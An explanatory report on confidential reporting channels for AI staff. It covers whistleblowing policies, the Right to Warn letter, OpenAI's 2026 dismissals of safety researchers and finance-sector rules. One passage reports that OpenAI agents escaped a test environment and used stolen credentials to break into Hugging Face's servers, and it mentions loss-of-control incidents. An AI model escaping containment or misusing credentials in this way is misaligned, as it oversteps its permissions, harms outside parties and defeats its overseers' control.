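# Industry-wide confidential reporting channels for AI safety concerns

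## What an industry-wide reporting channel is and who has asked for one

An industry-wide reporting channel lets staff of competing companies report safety or compliance failures to one body outside all of them. Finance, rail, aviation and the British drug industry have versions of it. In artificial intelligence, it would serve staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws define this group differently. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). As of early December 2026, no AI trade association is known to run a shared channel, though AI staff have been asking for something close to one since June 2024.

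### Channels, reports and concerns

A single-firm channel belongs to one employer and serves that employer's own staff, even where a contractor answers the calls. Microsoft's staff, for example, can use the company's ordinary reporting system to raise concerns about its frontier safety framework, anonymously if they wish, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The framework is the document that sets out how Microsoft handles dangerous capabilities. A regulator channel belongs to a public authority with legal powers over the firms.

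An industry-wide channel is run by a body outside the firms, but that body need not be public. It could be a charity or a trade association, which the firms in an industry fund and govern to pursue their shared interests. AI has a trade association, the Frontier Model Forum, and a standards authority is being planned. The body could also be a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry also funds but which sets and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a public regulator.

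A report is confidential if the receiver knows the name of the reporter, the person raising the concern, but keeps it from everyone else. It is anonymous if even the receiver doesn't know who the reporter is. Having the name lets the receiver contact the reporter with questions and judge whether they were in a position to know what they reported, but a stored name can leak. Both kinds of report usually need de-identification, which means removing details that could reveal who sent them.

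A safety concern may not involve a breach of law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company can create a clear risk by releasing a model without following its own safety policy, yet perhaps break no law. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids the employer to punish the reporter, and most such laws for private employees in the United States cover only reports of specific wrongdoing. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a legal institute's comments on the draft of the California report, cites two exceptions. A federal statute covers railway workers who report a hazardous safety condition in good faith, and an Illinois law covers a good-faith belief in a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or the public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right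 On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which calls for a similar federal law for AI staff, names New York as the exception among the states and omits Illinois, which an engineer without a lawyer could easily miss too.

A person's report of a concern also differs from an incident report. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim define incidents as events that harmed people, property or the environment, or could have. Bommasani and colleagues note that where the law requires incident reports, the duty typically falls on businesses, while users and the public may report voluntarily. A company files its incident report in its own name about an event, but an employee can raise a concern before any event has happened, and that concern may be about the company's own conduct.

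### One skipped test, three channels

Suppose a frontier developer's launch checklist requires a test of whether a new model helps people make biological weapons. The team tested an early version, then trained the model further and did not repeat the test. The launch is in nine days, and an engineer named Ana thinks the old result no longer holds. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and she cannot tell whether any law requires a second test. California and the EU both now have rules on model evaluation, as Kodama and Chen describe, but the company's checklist may require more than those rules do.

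The case is plausible. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that the company had pioneered parts of this kind of testing but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

Suppose Ana calls her employer's hotline. A contractor may take the call, but the report goes to the company's compliance or legal staff. They may not see why a second run matters, so they ask the head of safety, who understands and may be able to hold the launch that same afternoon. No outside channel can act that quickly. But everyone who reads the report works for the company that wants to launch. The compliance office has Ana's name if she gave it. Even if she didn't, perhaps only six people knew about the missing test, so her manager could guess who reported it.

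Suppose Ana instead writes to a body that serves all the frontier developers. An intake officer, ideally someone who has run such tests, reads her report, removes anything that could identify her, and asks a contact at the company whether anyone has tested the final version. The body can press for an answer, tell Ana what the company said, and warn other members if it sees the same shortcut elsewhere. It can delay the launch only if the member companies have signed rules that allow it to. Only the intake officer knows Ana's name, if anyone does. But the company can infer from the question that someone talked, and it will suspect the same six people. The officer could hide Ana better by waiting to combine her report with similar ones from other firms, but the model would be released by then.

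If Ana goes to a regulator, a public official reads her report. Depending on the statute, that official may be able to demand documents, order changes or fine the company, which is more than an industry body can usually do. But if no rule required the second run, the official may have nothing to enforce. The official may also know Ana's name, and if the matter ends up in court, the company's lawyers have a reason to try to learn it.

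These options can be combined. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, proposes that they report serious findings first to a designated senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body if the problem is grave or stays unresolved, and to a government body in exceptional cases. The paper adds that the channels outside the company may be hard to set up while the assessments remain voluntary.

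### The Right to Warn letter

The best-known request for a reporting channel outside the companies came on 4 June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name, but all four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. One of the seven, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million of equity when he left OpenAI by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

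The letter argues that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to share some of it with governments and none to share it with anyone else. Staff are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Yet confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that may be at fault, and ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks in question are not yet regulated.

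The signatories asked the companies for four commitments:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and no punishing such criticism by interfering with equity that staff have already earned.
2. A "verifiably anonymous process" by which current and former staff can take concerns to the board, to regulators, and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. A culture of open criticism in which staff may raise concerns with those same bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
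4. No retaliation against staff who publish risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

In the fourth commitment, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go public. A company that dislikes leaks therefore has its own reason to want a process its staff trust.

The letter asked each company to "facilitate" a process, but left open who the independent organisation would be, who would pay for it, and whether one organisation would serve every company. It therefore did not strictly ask for an industry-wide channel, though a single shared body would be a natural way to meet the request. The signatories also did not define "verifiably". Presumably they meant that reporters should be able to check how the system hides their identity, rather than take the company's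 word for it.

OpenAI answered that staff already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline, a safety and security committee led by board members and company safety leaders, question sessions with the board, and conversations with managers. It also stressed the need to protect its technology from unauthorised disclosures that could help malicious actors, as reported in Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. These internal routes partly meet the request for a channel to the board, but they don't include the regulators or the independent organisation.

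That September, Saunders, who had signed the letter, told the senators that insiders need "a clear point of contact" and legal protection.

### The hotline proposal and a service that resembles it

MIT Technology Review's *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (2024), published in the same month, made a more modest proposal for an informal hotline where AI staff could discuss a worry with experts outside their company. Employees could call before they knew whether there was anything to report, whereas the letter's process was meant to carry a concern to people with authority.

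Three months later OAISIS, a non-profit in Berlin, opened a similar service, which it announced in *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024). Karl Koch, one of the advocates of the federal law mentioned above, co-founded OAISIS, and the service now appears under the name AIWI. AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes the procedure. A worried employee writes a question that contains no confidential information and nothing that identifies the employer, and submits it through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from. The employee gets login details for a mailbox and has to keep checking it, because the service stores no address for sending notices. Staff then refine the question with the employee, sometimes on an anonymous call, and look for independent experts, who must accept confidentiality terms before they see it. The answers arrive in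 the same mailbox, and the service deletes everything after 21 days without activity.

In AIWI's example, an employee wonders whether his lab should publish its model evaluation results. AIWI's staff turn this into a general question about when any lab should publish such results, and gathering researchers' answers takes three weeks. The employee then tries to persuade his team. AIWI does nothing further, because it promises never to act on a question without consent. It also says that it cannot guarantee anonymity.

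Three weeks is too long for Ana. Third Opinion is also poorly placed to notice if staff at four companies ask about the same skipped test, because users remove the company's name and the service soon deletes the exchange. These precautions protect the person asking, but they also remove much of the information that people could learn from a shared channel.

### The case for a shared channel and the case against

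If one body received reports from the whole industry, staff could keep using the same channel when they changed jobs, as AI researchers often do. The body could also afford to hire specialists. AIWI's *Contact Hub* says that most organisations that support whistleblowers have no in-house AI expertise, and offers to provide some.

A shared receiver could also find patterns across firms. Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling incident reports can expose weaknesses that several systems share, and they cite research in which methods of bypassing one language model's safeguards worked on many others. Pooling reports about companies' conduct would probably help in a similar way. Reports that four companies skipped the same test would suggest that competition is leading them to cut testing, whereas a single report may reflect only one team's lapse.

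Pooling reports may also make insiders less reluctant to come forward. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a "first-mover" problem, in which insiders hold back until a colleague goes first. Mark MacGann, who exposed practices at Uber, says he waited many months for that reason. One response is a reporting escrow, a service that holds a report unread or unreleased until a set condition is met, such as the arrival of a second, matching report. Reports would also go to people outside the company, who have no launch date to meet and no say over Ana's next promotion.

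One objection to a trade association running the channel is that the companies staff complain about would fund the association and choose its board. The Right to Warn signatories wanted an independent organisation, and they had already said that they did not trust special corporate governance structures to overcome the companies' financial incentives. An association would have to show why it was any different. It also could not compel a company to answer, and it could do nothing about a refusal unless the members had agreed on a penalty beforehand.

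A shared channel can also be slower than a manager, who can fix some problems in an afternoon, and most people seem to try their manager first. *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, a campaign post, cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures that three-quarters of the people who won the agency's whistleblower awards had first tried to deal with the matter inside their organisation. Award winners are an unusual group, but the figure suggests that a shared channel would mostly receive reports from people whose employer had already failed to satisfy them.

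Speed matters most when a launch is days away, and much less for problems that last. Saunders testified that for long periods, security holes at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. A body that took a month to answer could still have been useful in that case. The objection about funding is more serious because it applies to every report, urgent or not. How serious it is depends on details such as who appoints the people who read the reports and whether an angry member can cut their budget.

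### Four tests of a credible channel

An employee deciding whether to use any channel, shared or not, has four things to ask of it.

1. Does the reporter stay unidentified? Withholding a name is not enough if the details give it away. AIWI tells its users to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading their question, and to ask whether that colleague could work out where it came from.

2. Does the reporter have protection from retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, blacklisting or other harm done to someone because they reported? Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. A marketing agency ran the survey, so the percentages deserve little weight, but a blacklist is a harm that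 one employer's promise cannot prevent. Dismissal is no remote prospect either: in October 2026 OpenAI's removal of three safety researchers became public, over what the company called mishandled information and the researchers dispute, as Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, recounts.

3. Does the report reach someone competent? Ana needs a reader who understands why further training can make an old test result worthless, and who knows which person at the company to ask about it.

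4. Does the reporter see something done? That might be a new test, a delayed launch, or a reasoned explanation of why the old result still holds. An anonymous reporter can only learn of it if the channel has a way to write back, which a mailbox like Third Opinion's provides. This test also pulls against anonymity, since almost anything the channel does about Ana's report will tell her company that somebody made one.

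## The routes AI staff have now, and the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Staff at a frontier developer can already take a safety concern to their employer, a public authority or a non-profit. Many also talk to counterparts at rival companies, and since autumn 2026 some have worked alongside outside assessors. Most start with their employer, as Ana probably would.

### The companies' own channels

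In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, sent developers a questionnaire about their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI answered it. The institute also graded the policies of eight companies, including Meta. The table combines the answers, the grades and later press reports.

| Company | Who receives reports | Anonymous reports | Public policy |
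|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Board or board committee, compliance, legal, human resources, an outside party | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, since October 2024 |
| Anthropic | Includes a route for complaints about executives | Yes, with technical protection | Not at the time of the survey; reportedly about to appear in late 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Includes a route for complaints about executives | Yes, with technical protection | Code of conduct, but not the internal policies |
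| Meta | Includes a channel run by an outside provider | Yes, with two-way messages | Largely, by the institute's marking |
| xAI | Managers, legal, human resources | Yes, with no stated technical protection | No |

Microsoft, whose ordinary reporting system accepts anonymous concerns, was in neither exercise.

All four companies that answered said their whistleblowing staff could open an investigation without management's approval, even into senior managers, and could bring in outside experts. Their policies differed more in which concerns they cover. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said theirs cover breaches of law, breaches of the company's own safety framework, safety concerns that involve no breach of a particular policy, pressure to weaken safety standards, and misleading statements about AI to outsiders. OpenAI selected all of these except the last, and xAI selected only breaches of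 law. Ana's report about the skipped test would therefore be covered at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but might not be at xAI unless a law required the test.

These are the companies' own descriptions of policies that outsiders mostly could not read. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts that OpenAI published its policy after a public controversy over its non-disclosure agreements. Transformer found the policy general, with little on specific protections. It also objected that reports go through the legal team, which would have to defend the company in any dispute over a complaint. But OpenAI's answers to the questionnaire list other recipients, including the board, so someone raising a concern does not have to go to the legal team first.

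OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that its policy broadly protects staff who go outside the company when internal channels fail. But the note attached to that answer mentions only government agencies that enforce laws, so an OpenAI employee who wrote to a trade association could not safely assume that the policy protected her.

Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. AIWI's founder welcomed the plan, particularly because no scandal or regulator had forced it. He wanted to see whether Anthropic would also publish figures on how staff used the channel and what came of their reports. OpenAI had not committed to publishing such figures.

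### The scores, and what insiders say

The Future of Life Institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items. Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, averaged 0.5 or less.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta received full marks for letting anonymous reporters exchange messages with investigators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also received full marks for protecting staff who report breaches of their company's safety commitments, while Meta and xAI received no marks for this.

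Marks were much lower for what happens next. On the quality of investigations, Google scored 3, OpenAI 2, and Anthropic and Meta 1. No company received a single point for any of the following:

- confirming within seven days that a report has arrived
- letting the reporter appeal against the outcome
- checking for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation
- protecting the employees who receive or investigate reports
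- measuring how well the system works
- setting rules on how long to keep reports
- training all staff in how to use the system
- having an outsider certify it

Some of these zeros may only reflect what the companies disclosed, since a firm could train its staff well and never mention it. The missing deadlines are better established, because OpenAI and xAI both said in the questionnaire that they promise no timetable for acknowledging a report, giving updates or reaching a result. With nine days until the launch, Ana would have no date by which anyone had to reply.

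A high mark among AI companies also isn't necessarily high by the standards of other industries. AIWI's *AI Companies*, which makes the case for its campaign to get the companies to publish their policies, cites an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands. Google ranked in the bottom three. That evaluation and the one comparing AI companies used different tests, so both results could be right.

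The campaign began at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill with support from more than 30 organisations and individual experts, according to AIWI. It grades companies only on openness. A company that says it has a policy but doesn't publish it is at Level 0. Level 1 requires publishing the full policy, including who may report, what they may report, how investigations work and what protection they get. Level 2 requires published evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, the outcomes, complaints of retaliation and the share of reporters who later left. In AIWI's comparison of six companies, only OpenAI reached Level 1 and none reached Level 2. AIWI points out that 54% of the companies in a Dutch study publish statistics on their whistleblowing cases. It also points out that a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets, and a company can publish its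 procedure while keeping every report private.

AIWI's founder told Transformer that one AI company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

AIWI also interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers. It reports that a large share did not know about their company's internal system or did not understand it. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or even that the channel was a trap. One person said it felt uncomfortable to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them, and thought dismissal less likely. At least one former insider said their company automatically told managers when someone took whistleblowing training.

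AIWI doesn't say how many interviews it did and is campaigning on the subject, so its findings can't show how common this distrust is. They do suggest that a better policy would not be enough by itself, because an employee who is afraid to be seen reading the policy won't find out that it offers anonymous messages. An outside channel could avoid this problem if staff could read about the channel without using a company system.

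### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that work on tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI then let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

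OpenAI put safety researcher Tomek Korbak on the team that worked with METR. The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Staff at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property out of view, while Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. METR had hired Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, to help read the logs. Korbak and Greenblatt communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

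Korbak's colleague Mikita Balesni was in touch with Greenblatt about a different subject, a possible agreement among companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read that text to catch misbehaviour. Greenblatt and Balesni each drafted a proposal for such an agreement. Balesni says he discussed his draft with a board member and a senior executive, got OpenAI's permission to speak to Greenblatt, and removed company secrets before sharing the draft. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, had signed a July letter in which more than a thousand staff of AI companies called for slower development.

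On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the company suspected Greenblatt was the leaker and wanted to read what the three had written to him on Signal. Some of the chats were set to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

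On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to continue letting its safety researchers talk openly with outside ones. The letter, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess".

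OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full. The company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also mentioned a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but did not explain it.

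### What is agreed and what is disputed

Both sides agree that Korbak's work included talking to METR, that he used Signal, and that OpenAI had not approved Signal for this purpose. OpenAI told the Journal that the use of Signal was not its only reason for the dismissals. Korbak answered that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations.

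The main dispute is over whether any of the three passed on confidential information, which all three deny. Greenblatt also denies being The Information's source. OpenAI says that the three broke its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI has published no evidence for this. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

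The two sides also disagree about the motive. Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. He says the company cited only how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

Wang's case differs from the other two. She says OpenAI told her it dismissed her over her access to an executive's email. By her account, quoted in Financial Express, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

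Nobody outside OpenAI can settle these questions from public information. The company may have evidence that it can't release without exposing secrets or inviting a lawsuit. Mowshowitz accepts that there can be legal, ethical and practical reasons to stay quiet, but he is sceptical of OpenAI because of its record. That record includes the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

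### When talking to outsiders is part of the job

The case is troubling even if OpenAI's account is correct. Korbak had permission to speak to METR, but a dispute over how he did so led to his dismissal. Permission to speak to an outside body does little to protect an employee unless it also covers what they may share and which tools they may use. The letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented, with OpenAI writing its internal policies as the work went on. Staff in that position can't easily tell what will later count as a breach.

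Precautions that protect a reporter can also look like concealment. AIWI's Third Opinion, for example, runs over Tor and soon deletes its exchanges. An employer that found Tor on Ana's phone, or a chat set to erase itself, could conclude what OpenAI's investigators seem to have concluded about Signal, and she would have no messages left to show that she had kept to the rules. The operators of a shared channel would have to give reporters a record to keep, or persuade member companies in advance that using the channel is never evidence of a leak.

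The dismissals may have discouraged others too. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and OpenAI says many of its researchers still work productively with outside safety groups. But an employee who knows only the public facts has reason to be cautious, because the company hasn't said which conduct it considered unacceptable. The Future of Life Institute had already found that no company explicitly protects employees who receive, investigate or support whistleblowing reports. Korbak took a similar risk by helping outsiders examine his own employer, though he wasn't handling a whistleblower's report.

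Anthropic has gone some way towards the kind of rule the researchers wanted. When it gave METR access to its systems in October, it told employees that they should share information with METR, except in listed categories that include model architectures, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic employees therefore know at least one limit on what they can share. But that exclusion would cover much of the detail behind a worry like Balesni's, because the proposal he was promoting concerned architectures that make a model's reasoning harder to read.

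### Public authorities

In September 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, issued an alert to workers across the industry, asking anyone who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at an AI company to report it through her office's confidential online portal. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, her office can already enforce the SHIELD Act, a state data security law, and has broad authority to pursue violations of law. The office also says it will use a federal law against hacking. From 1 January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents promptly, and the Attorney General will be able to sue violators.

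The law firm advises AI companies to expect more whistleblowing and warns that punishing someone who has complained, or may be about to, carries serious legal risk.

The portal invites reports of unsafe conduct as well as illegal conduct, but the office's powers mostly concern illegal conduct. A report that hackers could reach customers' personal data would fit the laws now in force, but Ana's would fit less well because neither the data-security law nor the hacking law has much to do with a test for biological weapons. RAISE will not apply until January. After that, her report might show that the company's published account of its safety measures was wrong, which would give the office more grounds to act.

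The EU AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, also has a secure reporting tool for insiders, launched in late 2025 according to Transformer. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive, passed in 2019, protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the EU has extended it to violations of the AI Act. An engineer in California may find the tool useful if her company sells its models in Europe, but the European protections may help her less in practice if the employer who could dismiss her is American.

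State governments have already shown that they will act on failures of this kind. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But a lawsuit filed after 80 incidents comes late for someone who wants to prevent the next one.

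### Support groups and colleagues elsewhere

AIWI is the main non-profit route built for AI insiders. Besides offering Third Opinion, it helps insiders find organisations that support whistleblowers. It also publicly rates their employers and privately offers to help those companies improve. Insiders may trust AIWI more because it criticises their employers in public, but the cease-and-desist letter suggests that some companies will trust it less. AIWI also can't make a company answer a question about a skipped test.

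Staff have also started to organise across companies. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about AI. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google then discussed it in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. One new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wants stronger safeguards and aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced the group that week. She encouraged people who stay at AI companies to think about how to use their leverage.

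Groups like this can ease the first-mover problem, and they work well for making joint demands. Wang guessed that the signatories of the July letter made up 8 to 10% of all frontier-lab employees. But a group chat is a poor place for Ana's report. Its members may work for her employer's rivals, so sharing details of an unreleased model there would be a leak, and anyone in the chat could forward them. She could ask in general terms whether others repeat their tests after further training. She might learn whether the shortcut is common, but asking would not get the test done before the launch.

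### Outside assessors

Ana might consider approaching assessors who work inside the companies, because they understand the systems and have no stake in the launch. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI says the agreements also support its commitments under a White House accord on AI safety. Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and how well OpenAI monitors them. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

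Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to. If another employee approaches them, Apollo's team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Suppose Ana works at OpenAI, isn't one of the chosen employees, and approaches one of Apollo's team in a corridor. OpenAI would know that she had something to say before she said it. The missing biological test is also outside the scope of Apollo's work.

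The other agreements do not clearly offer her more. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce can speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article describes at Apollo match Apollo's published terms, as reported by NPR. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She thinks conversations with staff matter because they show assessors what they have missed.

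OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. These terms make sense for a research project that handles trade secrets, but not for someone who wants to report the company without its knowledge. Apollo has the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so it could say if OpenAI had kept it away from staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

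METR's arrangement at Anthropic is closer to what someone reporting a concern would need. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story that NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff. An employee who used such an interview to report a skipped test would be talking to people who could understand the problem and might publish a finding about it.

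She still wouldn't have a full reporting channel. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a way to assess risk and hold the company publicly accountable. An assessor with that job may reasonably decide that one engineer's concern is outside the study. A published finding could also identify her if only six people knew about the test.

METR now works inside two competing developers, so it is closer than any other assessor to being a shared receiver of staff concerns. If staff at both companies told it about the same shortcut, it could recognise a pattern that neither company would see alone. Its separate agreements with the two companies would determine whether it could warn anyone, and each company has reason to keep its secrets from the other.

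## Channels run by single firms in regulated finance

Banks, insurers and brokers have worked for years under laws that set requirements for their internal reporting channels. AI companies are only beginning to face such laws. The financial firms' record is therefore the best evidence on how well a single-firm channel works when a regulator oversees it.

### What the law requires

The most detailed rules are British and appear in *SYSC 18 Whistleblowing*, a chapter of the handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. According to Miller's *FCA ramps up rules backing whistleblowers*, the main rules bind deposit-takers with more than £250 million in assets and insurers under the Solvency II regime, and serve as guidance for other firms.

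A bank under these rules must accept reports, including anonymous ones, by several methods. It must assess each report, pass it to the regulators where appropriate, give the reporter feedback where feasible, and record the outcome. It must also take reasonable steps to stop anyone under its control from punishing the reporter. Reports can concern breaches of the regulator's rules, breaches of the firm's own policies, or conduct likely to harm its reputation or finances, as the FCA's *Final Notice* (2018) on the Barclays case explains. Skipping a test that only an internal checklist required could therefore count.

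Each firm must also have a whistleblowers' champion, who oversees the integrity, independence and effectiveness of the channel. The FCA expects the champion to be a non-executive director, meaning a board member with no management job. The champion should have access to independent legal advice but need not handle reports.

The chapter also covers exit agreements, the subject of Daniel Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI. Any settlement with a worker must say that it doesn't prevent protected disclosures. The firm may not ask workers to reveal whether they have made one, or to declare that they know of nothing to report.

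A firm may pay a third party to run its channel, but it stays responsible for meeting the rules and has to consider conflicts of interest. The chapter doesn't appear to stop ten banks from hiring the same third party. Each bank would still be responsible for its own reports, so they would have ten single-firm channels that share a contractor.

American law requires less. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, applies to listed companies in every industry. The board's audit committee must set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to submit concerns confidentially and anonymously. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let companies design the procedures themselves. FINRA, an industry-funded regulator, also oversees brokers and runs a reporting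 channel shared across firms. Section 301 already covers Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, but a report that a company had skipped testing an AI model for biological risks would probably not count as an accounting or auditing complaint.

The European Union's rule for banks is more relevant to an industry-wide channel. Article 71 of its Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to let employees report breaches internally through a "specific, independent and autonomous channel", and allows "social partners" to provide that channel. This provision remains in the version on EUR-Lex consolidated to 11 January 2026. The FCA's chapter has a similar provision for investment firms.

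"Social partners" is the EU's term for employers' organisations and trade unions that negotiate with each other. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive refers to their right to enter into collective agreements. An employers' federation and a union could apparently agree on one channel for every bank in a country, provided it gave reporters the same confidentiality and protection from retaliation as reporting to the authorities would. A trade association acting alone fits the wording less well, because it represents only employers.

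Article 71 doesn't apply to AI companies, but it shows that lawmakers have accepted an "internal" channel that is outside the firm, as long as staff help set it up. An AI trade association that wanted to copy the arrangement would first need a union or similar body to negotiate it with.

### From intake to the regulator

Suppose Ana worked at a large British bank, and the skipped test was for a model that decides who gets a loan. She could phone or write to the bank's whistleblowing team. At Barclays in 2016, according to the FCA, this team was part of the compliance department. It registered each report, decided whether it counted as whistleblowing, and sent it to investigators, human resources or another part of compliance. The team treated reports from outsiders the same way, partly because it often couldn't tell whether an anonymous letter came from an employee.

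Investigators would then check the bank's testing records. The FCA's rules set no deadline for this, so Ana would be no better off on timing than at OpenAI or xAI. The bank would have to train its managers to keep her identity confidential and to treat the people she accused fairly.

The bank would record the outcome. At least once a year, its board must also receive a report on how well the channel works, without exposing individual reporters. That report doesn't go automatically to the FCA. But if Ana claimed that the bank had punished her for reporting, and the bank contested the claim at an employment tribunal and lost, it would have to tell the FCA promptly.

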